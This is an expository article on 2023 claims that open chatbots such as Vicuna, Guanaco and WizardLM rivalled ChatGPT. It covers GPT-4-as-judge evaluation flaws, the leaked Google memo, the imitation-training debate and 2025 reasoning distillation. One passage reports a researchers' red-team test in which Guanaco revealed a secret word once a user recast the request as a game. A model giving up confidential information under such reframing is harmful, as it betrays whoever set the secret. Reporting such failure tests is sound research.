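Some early coverage was careful. The Decoder's headline, "GPT-4 likes this chatbot almost as much as ChatGPT", accurately summarized the test, and its article twice mentioned that the team called the method non-scientific. MBZUAI, one of the universities involved, went further than the announcement in its press release *Collaboration releases Vicuna* (2023), calling Vicuna a "cost-effective rival to ChatGPT".

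The 90% figure also appeared in research papers. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *MiniGPT-4*, connected Vicuna to an image-recognition model so that it could describe pictures. They suspected that GPT-4's skill with images came from its more advanced language model, so it mattered to their argument that Vicuna was advanced too. They wrote that Vicuna was "reported to achieve 90% of ChatGPT's quality as per GPT-4's evaluation", and the sentence was still in the version published in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. gHacks' *MiniGPT-4 is as efficient and accessible as it gets* changed "reported to achieve" to "achieves". Both attributed the judgment to GPT-4, but neither mentioned that the test had only 80 questions or that its designers had called it non-scientific.

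### The Google memo

The best-known use of the Vicuna result is in an internal Google memo that argued, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". A moat is a lasting advantage that protects a business from competitors. The consultancy SemiAnalysis published the memo on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023). Patel and Ahmad say that they had verified the memo but disagreed with it, and that it gave only one employee's opinion. Fortune (2023) identified the employee as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, and reported that the memo had circulated inside Google since early April, though the memo's own timeline runs to 15 April.

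Sernau argued that people working on open models were improving them faster and more cheaply than Google could, and that Google should cooperate with them. He placed the Vicuna chart near the top, just after the claim that nobody will pay for a restricted model when free ones are "comparable in quality". Willison noticed that Sernau had also added labels to the chart, "2 weeks apart" between LLaMA and Alpaca and "1 week apart" between Alpaca and Vicuna.

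The second label is wrong. Sernau's timeline dates Vicuna's release to 19 March, eleven days before it was announced. Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February, Stanford announced Alpaca on 13 March and Vicuna followed on 30 March, so both gaps were 17 days. The labels make progress appear to speed up. If the first gap is counted from the leak of LLaMA's weights on 3 March, it was shorter than the second.

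Sernau was more careful about the 90% than many people who repeated it. His timeline puts "parity" with Bard in quotation marks and calls the evaluation method "suspect", but says Vicuna was "materially better than earlier variants". This was a fair reading, and MT-Bench later supported it, scoring Vicuna at 6.39 and Alpaca-13B at 4.53. But the caveat comes thousands of words after the chart, and in between he writes that the best open models were "already largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT".

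He had other evidence for this, since the timeline also cites human ratings of Koala and of OpenAssistant, whose developers reported that people preferred it to ChatGPT 48.3% of the time. He overstated the Koala result too, writing in a heading that "Real Humans Can't Tell the Difference" between Koala and ChatGPT and then, underneath, that ChatGPT "still holds a slight edge". Much of the memo is about the low cost and fast pace of fine-tuning, and that part of the argument doesn't depend on any of these comparisons.

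The memo gave the Vicuna chart a second round of publicity. On the day the memo appeared, The Next Platform, a trade publication, introduced the Vicuna comparison with "here is how it performs" and left out the warning that the test was non-scientific. It did expect people to argue about how the smaller models had been compared. It also wrote that Vicuna was available for commercial use, which Vicuna's announcement had explicitly ruled out.

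### Why other groups adopted the method

By June, several other groups had started using GPT-4 as a judge, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023). Its low price was an obvious attraction. Wang and colleagues put the cost of judging Vicuna against ChatGPT on all 80 questions at $2 for GPT-4 and $30 for each human annotator. GPT-4 was also faster. Their annotators took about three minutes per question, or four hours for the set. At the prices Mukherjee and colleagues list, $2 paid for at most 67,000 tokens, which their quota would have allowed GPT-4 to process in under seven minutes. A group could therefore test every new version of its model on the day that version finished training.

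GPT-4 also gave written reasons for its scores, which a crowd worker clicking on the better answer usually does not. Zheng and colleagues name "scalability and explainability" as the two main benefits of a model judge. Explainability was a smaller benefit than it looked, because the Vicuna prompt asked for the scores before the explanation. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation could not have influenced the scores, as Wang and colleagues point out.

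The test was easy to repeat because its questions and code were published, and it gave each model a single percentage, with ChatGPT at 100%. Critics used it too, including Mukherjee and colleagues, who argued that this kind of evaluation overestimated small models but reported in the same paper that Orca scored 101.5% on the Vicuna questions.

The Vicuna team archived the original evaluation code in the summer of 2023. LMSYS's *vicuna-blog-eval* (2023) advises against using the evaluation because the questions, which the team had called challenging in March, are "relatively easy" and the method does not address position bias.

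Other papers kept using the Vicuna questions. *Democratizing LLMs* (2023), an October paper on open models that revise their own answers, defends the choice by citing the Vicuna team's finding that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time. But the team had measured that agreement on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, not on the Vicuna questions. Three of the paper's ten average scores are above 100% of ChatGPT's score, and the highest is 103.5%. The same table gives averages that weight all nine categories equally, which raises the share of coding and mathematics from about 12% to 22%. With that weighting, the highest score is 99.0%.

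## Guanaco: "99.3% of ChatGPT" and what the same paper reported against it

In May 2023, two months after Vicuna, Tim Dettmers and three colleagues at the University of Washington released Guanaco, a family of chat models. The largest earned 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions. The team described the models in *QLoRA*, a paper mainly about a way to fine-tune with less memory. In the abstract, they report the 99.3% and then warn that the chatbot tests of the time were "not trustworthy" as measures of quality. Much of their evidence comes from their own tests of Guanaco.

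### Fine-tuning a model stored in 4 bits

LoRA trains a small correction alongside a model's frozen weights, but the frozen weights must still fit in GPU memory. At the usual 16 bits each, LLaMA-65B's weights take up 130 GB before training begins, and full fine-tuning needs more than 780 GB. QLoRA stores the frozen weights in 4 bits each and keeps only the LoRA matrices at 16. Training the 65B model then takes less than 48 GB, which fits on one professional GPU.

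Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the choice of values matters. The program splits the weights into blocks of 64 and divides each block by its largest absolute value, so that every weight lies between −1 and 1. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 fixed levels. Trained weights roughly follow a bell curve around zero, so the team put the levels about 0.08 apart near zero and about 0.3 apart at the extremes. The program also stores the number each block was divided by, and compressing these numbers saved another 3 GB on the 65B model. When the model uses a layer, the program converts that layer's weights back to 16 bits for the calculation. Training changes only the LoRA matrices, which can compensate for some of the rounding error.

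To check whether rounding the base model's weights to 4 bits hurt performance, Dettmers's team tuned all four sizes of LLaMA on two datasets, using both 16-bit and 4-bit base models. The average MMLU score was 53.0% with 16 bits and 53.1% with 4. The team acknowledged that it had not compared QLoRA with full fine-tuning at 33B and 65B, where it saves the most memory.

MMLU was enough to test the rounding, but QLoRA's appeal was that a university group could now tune 33B and 65B models, and many groups wanted to turn them into chatbots. The team trained more than 1,000 models and needed to tell which data made the best chatbot. It found no accepted procedure, so it used the Vicuna questions with GPT-4 as judge, then added tests of its own.

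The best results came from training on OpenAssistant's conversations, which volunteers had written in 35 languages. The team kept only the top-ranked reply at each point in a conversation, which left 9,209 examples. They called the tuned models Guanaco. OpenAssistant's rules forbade contributors to use GPT models, so Guanaco, unlike Vicuna, did not come from imitation training.

### Two answer orders, one average

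GPT-4 scored Guanaco-65B's and ChatGPT's answers side by side on all 80 questions, once in each order. Guanaco's score was 96.7% of ChatGPT's when ChatGPT's answer came first and 101.9% when Guanaco's came first. The published 99.3% is the average of the two.

Averaging the scores from both answer orders improved on the Vicuna test, and the team recommended it to others. But it makes 99.3% a poor comparison with Vicuna's 92%, which came from a test that put ChatGPT's answer first. With that order, Guanaco scored 96.7%, and Vicuna scored 91.2% when Dettmers's team retested it.

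The 99.3% score has a 95% confidence interval of 94.9% to 103.7%, so Guanaco-65B could have been a little worse than ChatGPT or a little better. The interval also overlaps those of Guanaco-33B (97.8%), Vicuna (94.9%) and Bard (94.8%). The team suspected that this uncertainty came from the scoring scale, since an 8 out of 10 has no fixed meaning from one question to the next.

In the published scores, Vicuna-13B and OpenAssistant's own 33B model have identical figures for both orders, the average and the interval, which looks like a copying error. Oddly, GPT-4's score dropped from 119.4% to 110.1% when its answer came first, while every other model scored higher.

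### The Elo tournament

To avoid the scale, the team also ran a tournament of pairwise comparisons, with ties allowed. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each comparison on the Vicuna questions. GPT-4 judged comparisons on the same questions and on another 953 prompts from OpenAssistant data that the team had kept out of training. The table gives the Elo ratings, with ranks in brackets.

| Model | Vicuna questions, human judges | Vicuna questions, GPT-4 | 953 OpenAssistant prompts, GPT-4 |
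|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1176 (1) | 1348 (1) | 1294 (1) |
| Guanaco-65B | 1023 (2) | 1022 (2) | 1008 (3) |
| Guanaco-33B | 1009 (4) | 992 (3) | 1002 (4) |
| Vicuna-13B | 984 (5) | 974 (4) | 936 (5) |
| ChatGPT | 916 (7) | 966 (5) | 1015 (2) |
| Guanaco-13B | 975 (6) | 913 (6) | 885 (6) |
| Guanaco-7B | 1010 (3) | 879 (8) | 860 (7) |
| Bard | 909 (8) | 902 (7) | – |

The crowd workers ranked Guanaco-7B third and ChatGPT seventh. Their ratings predict that Guanaco-7B would win 63% of its comparisons with ChatGPT, counting ties as half wins. GPT-4, judging answers to the same questions, ranked Guanaco-7B last, and its ratings predict 38%.

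The crowd workers probably overrated Guanaco-7B. They also rated it above Guanaco-13B and level with Guanaco-33B, although all three had the same training data and the larger ones had better base models. Dettmers's team doesn't seem to have believed the result either, since it wrote later in the paper that tuned 7B models "do not reach the quality of ChatGPT". The two rankings agree on the order of 22 of the 28 pairs of models, and five of the six disagreements involve Guanaco-7B.

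On the OpenAssistant prompts, ChatGPT came second, 7 points ahead of Guanaco-65B. That lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, which is practically a tie and doesn't refute the parity claim. But the prompts favoured Guanaco, which was trained on other conversations from the same collection. With the same judge, Guanaco had led ChatGPT by 56 points on the Vicuna questions, and that lead disappeared on the OpenAssistant test, which was twelve times as long. No humans rated the answers to the OpenAssistant prompts.

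The paper's introduction prints GPT-4's ratings on the Vicuna questions by themselves, with an interval of 1 point either way, which is far too narrow. The team calculated the ratings 10,000 times from the same judgments, shuffling their order each time, so the interval seems to include variation from the order of the judgments but not from the choice of the 80 questions. When GPT-4 compared Guanaco-65B directly with ChatGPT, Guanaco's win rate was 58%, counting ties as half wins. With 80 questions, the margin of error on that rate is up to 11 percentage points, or nearly 80 Elo points.

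### How far the judges agreed

The team measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two judges. Kappa was 0.42 among the crowd workers, and lower when both models were strong. It was 0.25 between GPT-4 and the crowd workers' majority vote. If every judge had used the three verdicts (first answer, second answer, tie) equally often, these values would correspond to agreement on about 61% and 50% of comparisons, compared with 33% by chance.

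The researchers often disagreed with each other when they compared answers from ChatGPT and Guanaco-65B by hand. No judge could have matched them all closely, so the agreement score of 0.25 doesn't prove that GPT-4 judged badly. The abstract calls GPT-4 "a cheap and reasonable alternative to human evaluation", a claim based on rankings of whole models, for which the team reports a correlation of 0.55 between GPT-4 and human rankings. GPT-4's verdicts on single answers matched people's preferences much less well.

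GPT-4 also rated itself at 1348, while the crowd workers rated it at 1176. Against an opponent rated 1000, a rating of 1348 predicts an expected score of 88%, and 1176 predicts 73%. GPT-4 may have favoured its own writing, and the team called for more work on such biases. Inconsistent votes by the crowd workers could also explain some of the difference, because they bring all the ratings closer to the average.

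### Good at exams, bad at chat

The team tuned LLaMA-13B on eight datasets and gave each resulting model both MMLU and the Vicuna questions. Untuned, LLaMA-13B scored 46.9% on MMLU.

| Training data | MMLU | Vicuna questions, relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| Unnatural Instructions | 48.1% | 60.5% |
| Alpaca | 47.8% | 69.4% |
| OpenAssistant (Guanaco) | 46.4% | 90.4% |
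| HH-RLHF | 44.6% | 62.5% |
| LongForm | 43.2% | 53.6% |
| Chip2 | 41.6% | 59.5% |
| Self-Instruct | 33.3% | 49.1% |

Training on FLAN v2, a collection of 1,836 academic language tasks rewritten as instructions, produced the best model on MMLU and the worst on the Vicuna questions. The team attributed this to models doing well on tests that resemble their training data. FLAN v2 consists largely of short questions with short answers, which prepare a model well for a multiple-choice exam like MMLU but poorly for Vicuna tasks such as writing a travel blog post.

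Guanaco-7B scored 87.0% on the Vicuna questions, while LLaMA-65B tuned on Alpaca's data, with about nine times as many parameters, scored 70.7%. On MMLU the larger model was far ahead, with 62.5% to Guanaco-7B's 36.6%, which is not far above guessing. Guanaco-65B scored 62.2% on MMLU, slightly below the untuned base model's 63.4% and well below ChatGPT's 70.0%.

Much of the pattern at 13B comes from FLAN v2 alone. The rank correlation between the two columns is 0.14 with all eight datasets and 0.71 without FLAN v2. So these results don't show a general conflict between training for chat and training for exams.

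A second group, Wang and colleagues, soon found the same gap in *How Far Can Camels Go?*. They tuned LLaMA-13B on each of twelve datasets. The model tuned on FLAN v2 again scored highest on MMLU (50.6%) and lowest when GPT-4 judged open-ended answers, beating text-davinci-003 only 3.2% of the time. Tuning on OpenAssistant's data gave 43.3% on MMLU and a win rate of 58.1%. ShareGPT's conversations gave good results on both, with 49.3% and 70.5%. The answers in the training data averaged 31 tokens for FLAN v2, 213 for OpenAssistant and 358 for ShareGPT. Across the 13B models, win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in an answer. That doesn't prove GPT-4 was rewarding length alone, since a fuller answer is often more useful.

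### Errors the team went looking for

Dettmers's team also tried to make Guanaco-65B fail and published the results. The model confidently named the wrong person when asked who popularised an obscure song. When told to keep a word secret, it refused a direct request for the word but revealed it when the user called the exchange a game. When asked to factorise 1833, it said the number was prime and then listed factors. The paper's own answer, 3 × 17 × 43, is also wrong, because that equals 2193. The correct factorisation is 3 × 13 × 47. Judges who only read the answers would easily miss errors like these.

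### How the claim and the method held up

Later tests put Guanaco clearly behind ChatGPT. LMSYS reported that by June 2023, votes from Chatbot Arena users had given Guanaco-33B a rating of 1065 and ChatGPT 1130. Those ratings predict that Guanaco-33B would get 41% of the votes in matchups with ChatGPT, but the crowd workers in *QLoRA* had rated it 93 points above ChatGPT. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 gave Guanaco-65B 6.41 out of 10 and ChatGPT 7.94. Vicuna-13B, a fifth of Guanaco-65B's size, scored 6.39.

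Dettmers's team deserves credit for publishing the details that let readers question its headline figure: both answer orders, the confidence interval, the human ratings that made little sense and the larger test that ChatGPT narrowly won. It also searched for Vicuna questions in Guanaco's training data and found none. The team was sometimes less careful in its wording, and wrote in one passage that QLoRA can produce "state-of-the-art chatbots that rival ChatGPT" without limiting this to the Vicuna questions.

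The evidence for QLoRA as a training method came from tests separate from the chat comparison, in which the team trained models in 4-bit and 16-bit precision on the same data and scored them on benchmarks with answer keys. The team's code became part of Hugging Face's Transformers, a widely used library for open models. QLoRA became a standard way to tune large models on limited hardware, long after people had stopped citing Guanaco as ChatGPT's equal.

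### Past 100%

Other groups kept publishing scores relative to ChatGPT's. The WizardLM team, which tuned LLaMA on instructions that ChatGPT had made harder, wrote a test of 218 questions covering 29 skills. They first advertised that their model had more than 90% of ChatGPT's capacity on 17 of those skills. The WizardLM project page gives an average of 97.8% for the 30B version. WizardLMTeam's *WizardLM 13B V1.2* lists the later results alongside MT-Bench scores, which the table converts to percentages of ChatGPT's 7.94.

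| Model | Published relative score | Questions | MT-Bench, relative to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 80 (Vicuna) | 80% |
| Guanaco-65B | 99.3% | 80 (Vicuna), both orders | 81% |
| WizardLM-13B V1.0 | 89.1% | 218 (WizardLM) | 80% |
| WizardLM-30B V1.0 | 97.8% | 218 (WizardLM) | 88% |
| WizardLM-13B V1.1 | 99.3% | 218 (WizardLM) | 85% |
| WizardLM-13B V1.2 | 101.4% | 218 (WizardLM) | 89% |

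The 13B V1.1 model beat the older 30B model on its developers' own test but scored lower on MT-Bench. It also solved only 25.0% of the problems on HumanEval, a coding benchmark, compared with 37.8% for the 30B model.

The WizardLM team's percentages may also be several points too high because of answer order. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested Vicuna-13B on the 218 questions, it scored 77.1% with ChatGPT's answer first and 84.9% with Vicuna's first. They noted that the higher figure was close to the WizardLM team's, which suggests that the team put ChatGPT's answers second. The abstract of the ICLR version of *WizardLM* compares the model with Alpaca and Vicuna and no longer mentions ChatGPT.

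In July 2023, OpenChat reported that a LLaMA-13B model tuned on about 6,000 GPT-4 conversations from ShareGPT reached 105.7% of ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions. A version that could read longer texts reached 106.6%, and even a related model built for programming reached 102.5%. By then the test left little room for higher scores. ChatGPT had earned 693 of 800 points in the original Vicuna comparison, so a perfect score would have been only 115%, and GPT-4 had already averaged 114.5% in Dettmers's test.

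OpenChat then switched to win rates, without explaining how it counted ties. It reported that the second version of its model beat ChatGPT 79.4% of the time on the Vicuna questions and 50.9% on MT-Bench. The group's September paper, *OpenChat* (2023), described a successor built on Llama 2. With GPT-4 judging both tests, the successor's win rate against ChatGPT was 85.0% on the Vicuna questions and 57.5% on MT-Bench.

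## The dispute over imitation training: style or ability

By the summer of 2023, several models trained on answers from ChatGPT or GPT-4 had approached or passed ChatGPT's score on the Vicuna questions. Researchers disagreed about what these models had learned. In May, Gudibande and colleagues, the Berkeley group behind Koala, argued that imitation training taught a model to sound like ChatGPT but added little to its knowledge or skill. Other groups thought imitation training could teach more if the data were better. The question came up again in 2025, when small models trained on a stronger model's reasoning became good at competition mathematics.

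### The Berkeley experiments

The group imitated ChatGPT in two ways. For broad imitation, it gathered answers already online: about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 answers from a public dataset that compares ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 exchanges with chatbots on the messaging service Discord. For targeted imitation, it took ten examples from Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions on topics Wikipedia covers, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style, with answers only a few words long.

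The researchers tuned three base models (GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 billion and 13 billion) on 300,000 to 150 million tokens of imitation data. This let them compare the benefit of more data with that of a larger base model.

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues used 255 prompts to compare the models with ChatGPT, after removing any that closely resembled a training example. Three crowd workers from a pool of 71 judged each pair of answers without knowing which model had written which, and the majority decided. Ties were allowed. GPT-4 also judged answers to the same prompts. They ran three tests with answer keys as well: MMLU, Natural Questions and the coding benchmark HumanEval. The conference version, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (2024), added the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K and a test of summarising news articles. The researchers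 spent about $5,000 on human ratings.

### High ratings, low scores

The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. More training data hardly changed the ratings, but a larger base model improved them. GPT-4's ratings followed the same pattern but favored ChatGPT slightly more.

On all four benchmarks scored against answer keys, adding more broad imitation data improved the model little or made it worse. The table shows percent accuracy on Natural Questions and a score from 0 to 100 for how much the news summaries overlap with reference summaries.

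| Model | Training data | Natural Questions | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 17 | 22.2 |
| LLaMA-7B | Broad imitation | 10 | 28.7 |
| LLaMA-7B | Targeted imitation | 22 | 29.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | None | 20 | 27.3 |
| LLaMA-13B | Broad imitation | 15 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-13B | Targeted imitation | 27 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT | – | 31 | 39.9 |

Broad imitation training lowered LLaMA-13B's accuracy on Natural Questions from 20% to 15%, although crowd workers liked the trained model's answers. Targeted imitation training raised accuracy from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT.

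Some of these changes probably come from the format of the answers. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, and the prompt asked for one or two words. A model trained on long, chatty answers could give the right name and still be marked wrong for putting it in a sentence. The 6,000 targeted examples trained the model to use the short format, but they can't have contained many of the facts in the test. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the drops to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

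MMLU is better evidence, because the team scored it by checking which answer letter the model gave the highest probability, so a chatty style could not lower the score. Broad imitation brought little or no improvement on MMLU either. Summarization is an exception to the group's general conclusion. Broad imitation helped both LLaMA models summarize, and the 7B model did almost as well with it as with targeted training on 200,000 summaries.

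### What the models had copied

To explain the high ratings, the group measured how closely the models' answers resembled ChatGPT's. It also had ChatGPT answer each question a second time to show how similar two of ChatGPT's own answers would be.

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens of imitation data | 150M tokens | ChatGPT's second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
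| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Overlap in words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The imitation model had ChatGPT's authoritative tone after training on only 20 million tokens, and after 150 million it used lists almost as consistently as ChatGPT. A crowd worker who judged by structure and confidence would have had trouble telling the two models apart.

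One of the paper's example questions is how the actor-critic method improves on REINFORCE, an older method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. REINFORCE adjusts the program's behaviour using the rewards it collects, which vary a lot from one attempt to the next. Actor-critic methods add a critic, a component that estimates how good a situation is, which makes the adjustments less erratic. ChatGPT's answer explained this and was mostly correct.

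The imitation model's answer had the same layout as ChatGPT's, with an introduction, a list of differences and a closing summary. But it described REINFORCE as having a separate critic for every action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. It also described the policy and the actor as two things the program learns, though the actor is the policy. Someone who didn't know the subject would have no reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer. The researchers picked this example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such errors occurred.

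The models also learned to decline the requests that ChatGPT declined, so their output became less toxic as training went on. The group counted this as a real benefit of imitation, since it saves a developer from paying people to write examples of refusals.

### Why the group blamed the base model

Gudibande and colleagues argued that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the training that produces the base model, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to bring that knowledge out. Their largest imitation dataset had 150 million tokens, while Meta trained LLaMA-13B on 1 trillion, about 6,700 times as many. They thought matching ChatGPT in every area would take an imitation dataset much closer in size to LLaMA-13B's training data, and that open developers would do better to build stronger base models.

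They also repeated a warning from John Schulman of OpenAI and others that imitation could make a model less truthful. Suppose ChatGPT can correctly name the author of an obscure book but the base model cannot. Training the base model on ChatGPT's answer may mainly teach it to name someone whenever it is asked who wrote a book, including books whose authors it never learned.

The group listed several reasons why its conclusions might be wrong. ChatGPT's training data might have contained the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate its lead. The study collected data only in simple ways and used size as a stand-in for the quality of a base model. It also trained models only to copy answers, though a developer could also use ChatGPT's judgments for reinforcement learning.

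The 2023 abstract concludes that "model imitation is a false promise". The 2024 conference abstract is milder, describing imitation as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic output, but as falling short in many other ways. It also changes the claim that broadly matching ChatGPT "would require" enormous imitation datasets to "may require". The main results did not change, and "false promise" stayed in the title.

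The study appeared three weeks after the leaked Google memo about open models, and Gudibande and colleagues drew nearly the opposite lesson for business. They thought a company with a much better base model could keep its lead, while a company that relied on its own fine-tuning data and a freely available base model would be easy to copy.

### LIMA: a thousand examples

Earlier that month, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), a team from Meta and several universities, had made a similar but much more hopeful argument about pretraining in *LIMA*. They tuned LLaMA-65B on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from an academic dataset. LIMA was not an imitation model, since none of the answers came from ChatGPT.

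The LIMA paper proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which format to use with people. If so, a small number of good examples should be enough to tune it.

Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer as good or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003. As in the Berkeley study, these shares include ties, so GPT-4 won 57% of its comparisons outright. LIMA also did better than the fifth model, a 65B model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

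The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from a smaller test of LIMA, whose training data had no conversations. In ten live chats, the team rated 45% of its replies excellent. After the team added 30 sample conversations and retrained the model, this rose to 76%, and failed replies fell from 15 out of 42 to 1 out of 46. Thirty conversations can't have taught the model much about the world, so it must already have had most of what it needed.

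LIMA's ratings against other models are weaker evidence, since they depend on the kind of judgment that the Berkeley group had found unreliable. Zhou's team graded 50 answers itself and found that 44 met the prompt's requirements, but it did not report results on benchmarks like MMLU. Members of the team also wrote 230 of the 300 test prompts, and the team acknowledged that these writers had been in contact with the writers of the training prompts. It warned that LIMA was less robust than a commercial product and that writing such careful training examples was hard to scale up.

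LIMA and the Berkeley study therefore agree that a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining. LIMA showed that a strong base model needs little tuning to become a pleasant assistant, and the Berkeley study showed that a model can be pleasant to use but still weak.

### Orca: copying the explanation

In June 2023, Mukherjee's group argued that imitation models had been learning from the wrong kind of answer. An ordinary ChatGPT answer often gives a conclusion with little of the reasoning behind it. The group trained Orca, a model based on LLaMA-13B, on millions of explanation traces, which are answers in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 explained their reasoning. *TraceForge* (2026) lists Orca as an early example of training on such traces.

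Orca matched ChatGPT on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning puzzles on which Vicuna had reached only 48% of ChatGPT's score, but trailed it on the AGIEval exams. Because BIG-Bench Hard is graded against an answer key, Orca's result there was much harder to dismiss as style than a high rating from GPT-4.

The comparison still favored Orca, because the group tested both models without asking them to reason step by step. ChatGPT's score on these puzzles depends heavily on the prompt. Chia, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *INSTRUCTEVAL*, list it at 49.5%, while Wang and colleagues, in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, measured 66.1% after showing ChatGPT worked examples. Orca had learned to do better without such help, but it had not necessarily matched ChatGPT's best performance.

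### Tulu: many datasets, many tests

Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of 2023. They tuned LLaMA-13B on each of twelve datasets. They also trained a family of models called Tulu on a combination of seven of those datasets, some written by people and some by OpenAI's models. Their results for 13B models, in percent, show what imitation added on each test.

| Test | Untuned LLaMA-13B | Tuned on ShareGPT | Tulu 13B | ChatGPT |
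|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam knowledge) | 42.3 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 67.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 14.5 | 27.0 | 40.5 | 76.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 39.3 | 40.4 | 43.3 | 66.1 |
| TyDi QA (reading in 11 languages) | 43.2 | 30.5 | 45.6 | 51.9 |
| HumanEval (coding, ten attempts) | 28.6 | 34.1 | 35.9 | 88.4 |

Training on ShareGPT's conversations improved the model on four of the five tests, which contradicts the Berkeley finding of little or no benefit. But most of the gains were small compared with ChatGPT's lead, and the model became much worse at reading other languages. Imitation probably had little to do with Tulu's better result in mathematics, because training only on a dataset of human-written, step-by-step solutions produced almost the same score (40.0%).

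Training on ShareGPT also raised LLaMA-13B's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, from 23.6% to 60.0%. ChatGPT scored 75.2%. A model can apparently learn from ChatGPT to avoid well-known falsehoods without learning many new facts.

Wang and colleagues responded directly to the Berkeley study. They agreed that existing datasets had not brought open models close to ChatGPT, but thought imitation could achieve much more if the data covered a wide range of skills. The best of their models on each test reached, on average, 87% of ChatGPT's score. Tulu 65B, a single model used for every test, averaged 56.7% to ChatGPT's 72.3%, or 78% of ChatGPT's score.

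Their results also support the Berkeley group's advice about base models. With the same tuning data, models of about 7 billion parameters averaged 22% when built on Meta's older OPT, 26% on Pythia, 38% on LLaMA and 46% on Llama 2. Changing the tuning data at 7B was unlikely to make up a difference that large.

Preference judgments again hid some of the weaknesses. GPT-4 gave Tulu 7B a higher win rate than a 65B model tuned only on human-written data (48.6% to 43.4%). But when 18 researchers and students judged answers one at a time, they found more of the 65B model's answers acceptable than Tulu 7B's.

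Chia and colleagues' view was closer to the Berkeley group's. They found that Vicuna-13B averaged only 1.0 point above its base model on five problem-solving benchmarks, while ChatGPT led the base model by 26 points. They criticised claims like "90% ChatGPT Quality" for suggesting that anyone could easily reproduce such a capable model.

Vicuna gained 3.5 points on MMLU in that study, so the lack of gain in the Berkeley experiments may be related to how the group trained its models. Both versions of the group's paper give a learning rate of 0.002, while Zhou's team used 0.00001 for LIMA. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the weights, and a rate 200 times as high could damage a base model's knowledge, though 0.002 may be a misprint.

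### Reasoning traces in 2025

The strongest evidence against the 2023 conclusion came from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Its R1 model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek trained it largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to problems in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The company then generated 800,000 examples with R1 and tuned smaller open models on them, a process usually called distillation. As in the 2023 experiments, the smaller models learned only by copying a stronger model's output.

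*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes results on AIME, an American math competition with 30 problems a year for strong high-school students, and GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3% | 49.9% |
| Qwen 1.5B, distilled from R1 | 28.9% | 33.8% |
| Qwen 7B, distilled from R1 | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% |
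| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8% | 71.5% |

The distilled 32B model scored within about seven points of its teacher on AIME and far above the same base model trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also beat the latter on coding. A confident tone cannot explain these scores, because the tests check only the final answer.

Distillation did not need a huge dataset either. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025) had R1 solve the 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023 and tuned the base model Qwen2.5-32B on all the solutions, including the wrong ones, which made up about 15%. The model's accuracy rose from 16.8% to 61.2% on AIME 2024 and from 8.3% to 50.0% on AIME 2025, an exam held after R1's release. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) describes two similarly small datasets from other groups,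 s1 with 1,000 examples and LIMO with 817, though LIMO's examples averaged over 7,000 tokens each.

These results overturn one part of the Berkeley conclusion, which listed problem solving among the abilities that imitation failed to improve. Gudibande's group had expected real progress to need a vast amount of data, but it had also found that targeted imitation worked, and 920 solutions to competition problems are narrowly targeted training data. The benefit spread further than the group's targeted experiment would suggest, since the model Hu's team trained on mathematics also improved from 34.9% to 60.0% on GPQA Diamond.

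The base model still mattered. Untuned Qwen2.5-32B solved 46.9% of AIME 2024 problems at least once in eight attempts. The base model therefore already had much of the ability, and tuning made it use that ability more reliably, as the Berkeley group's view of fine-tuning would predict. Tuning probably added some ability too, because the distilled model solved more problems in one attempt than the base model did in eight. DeepSeek also concluded that further progress might require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

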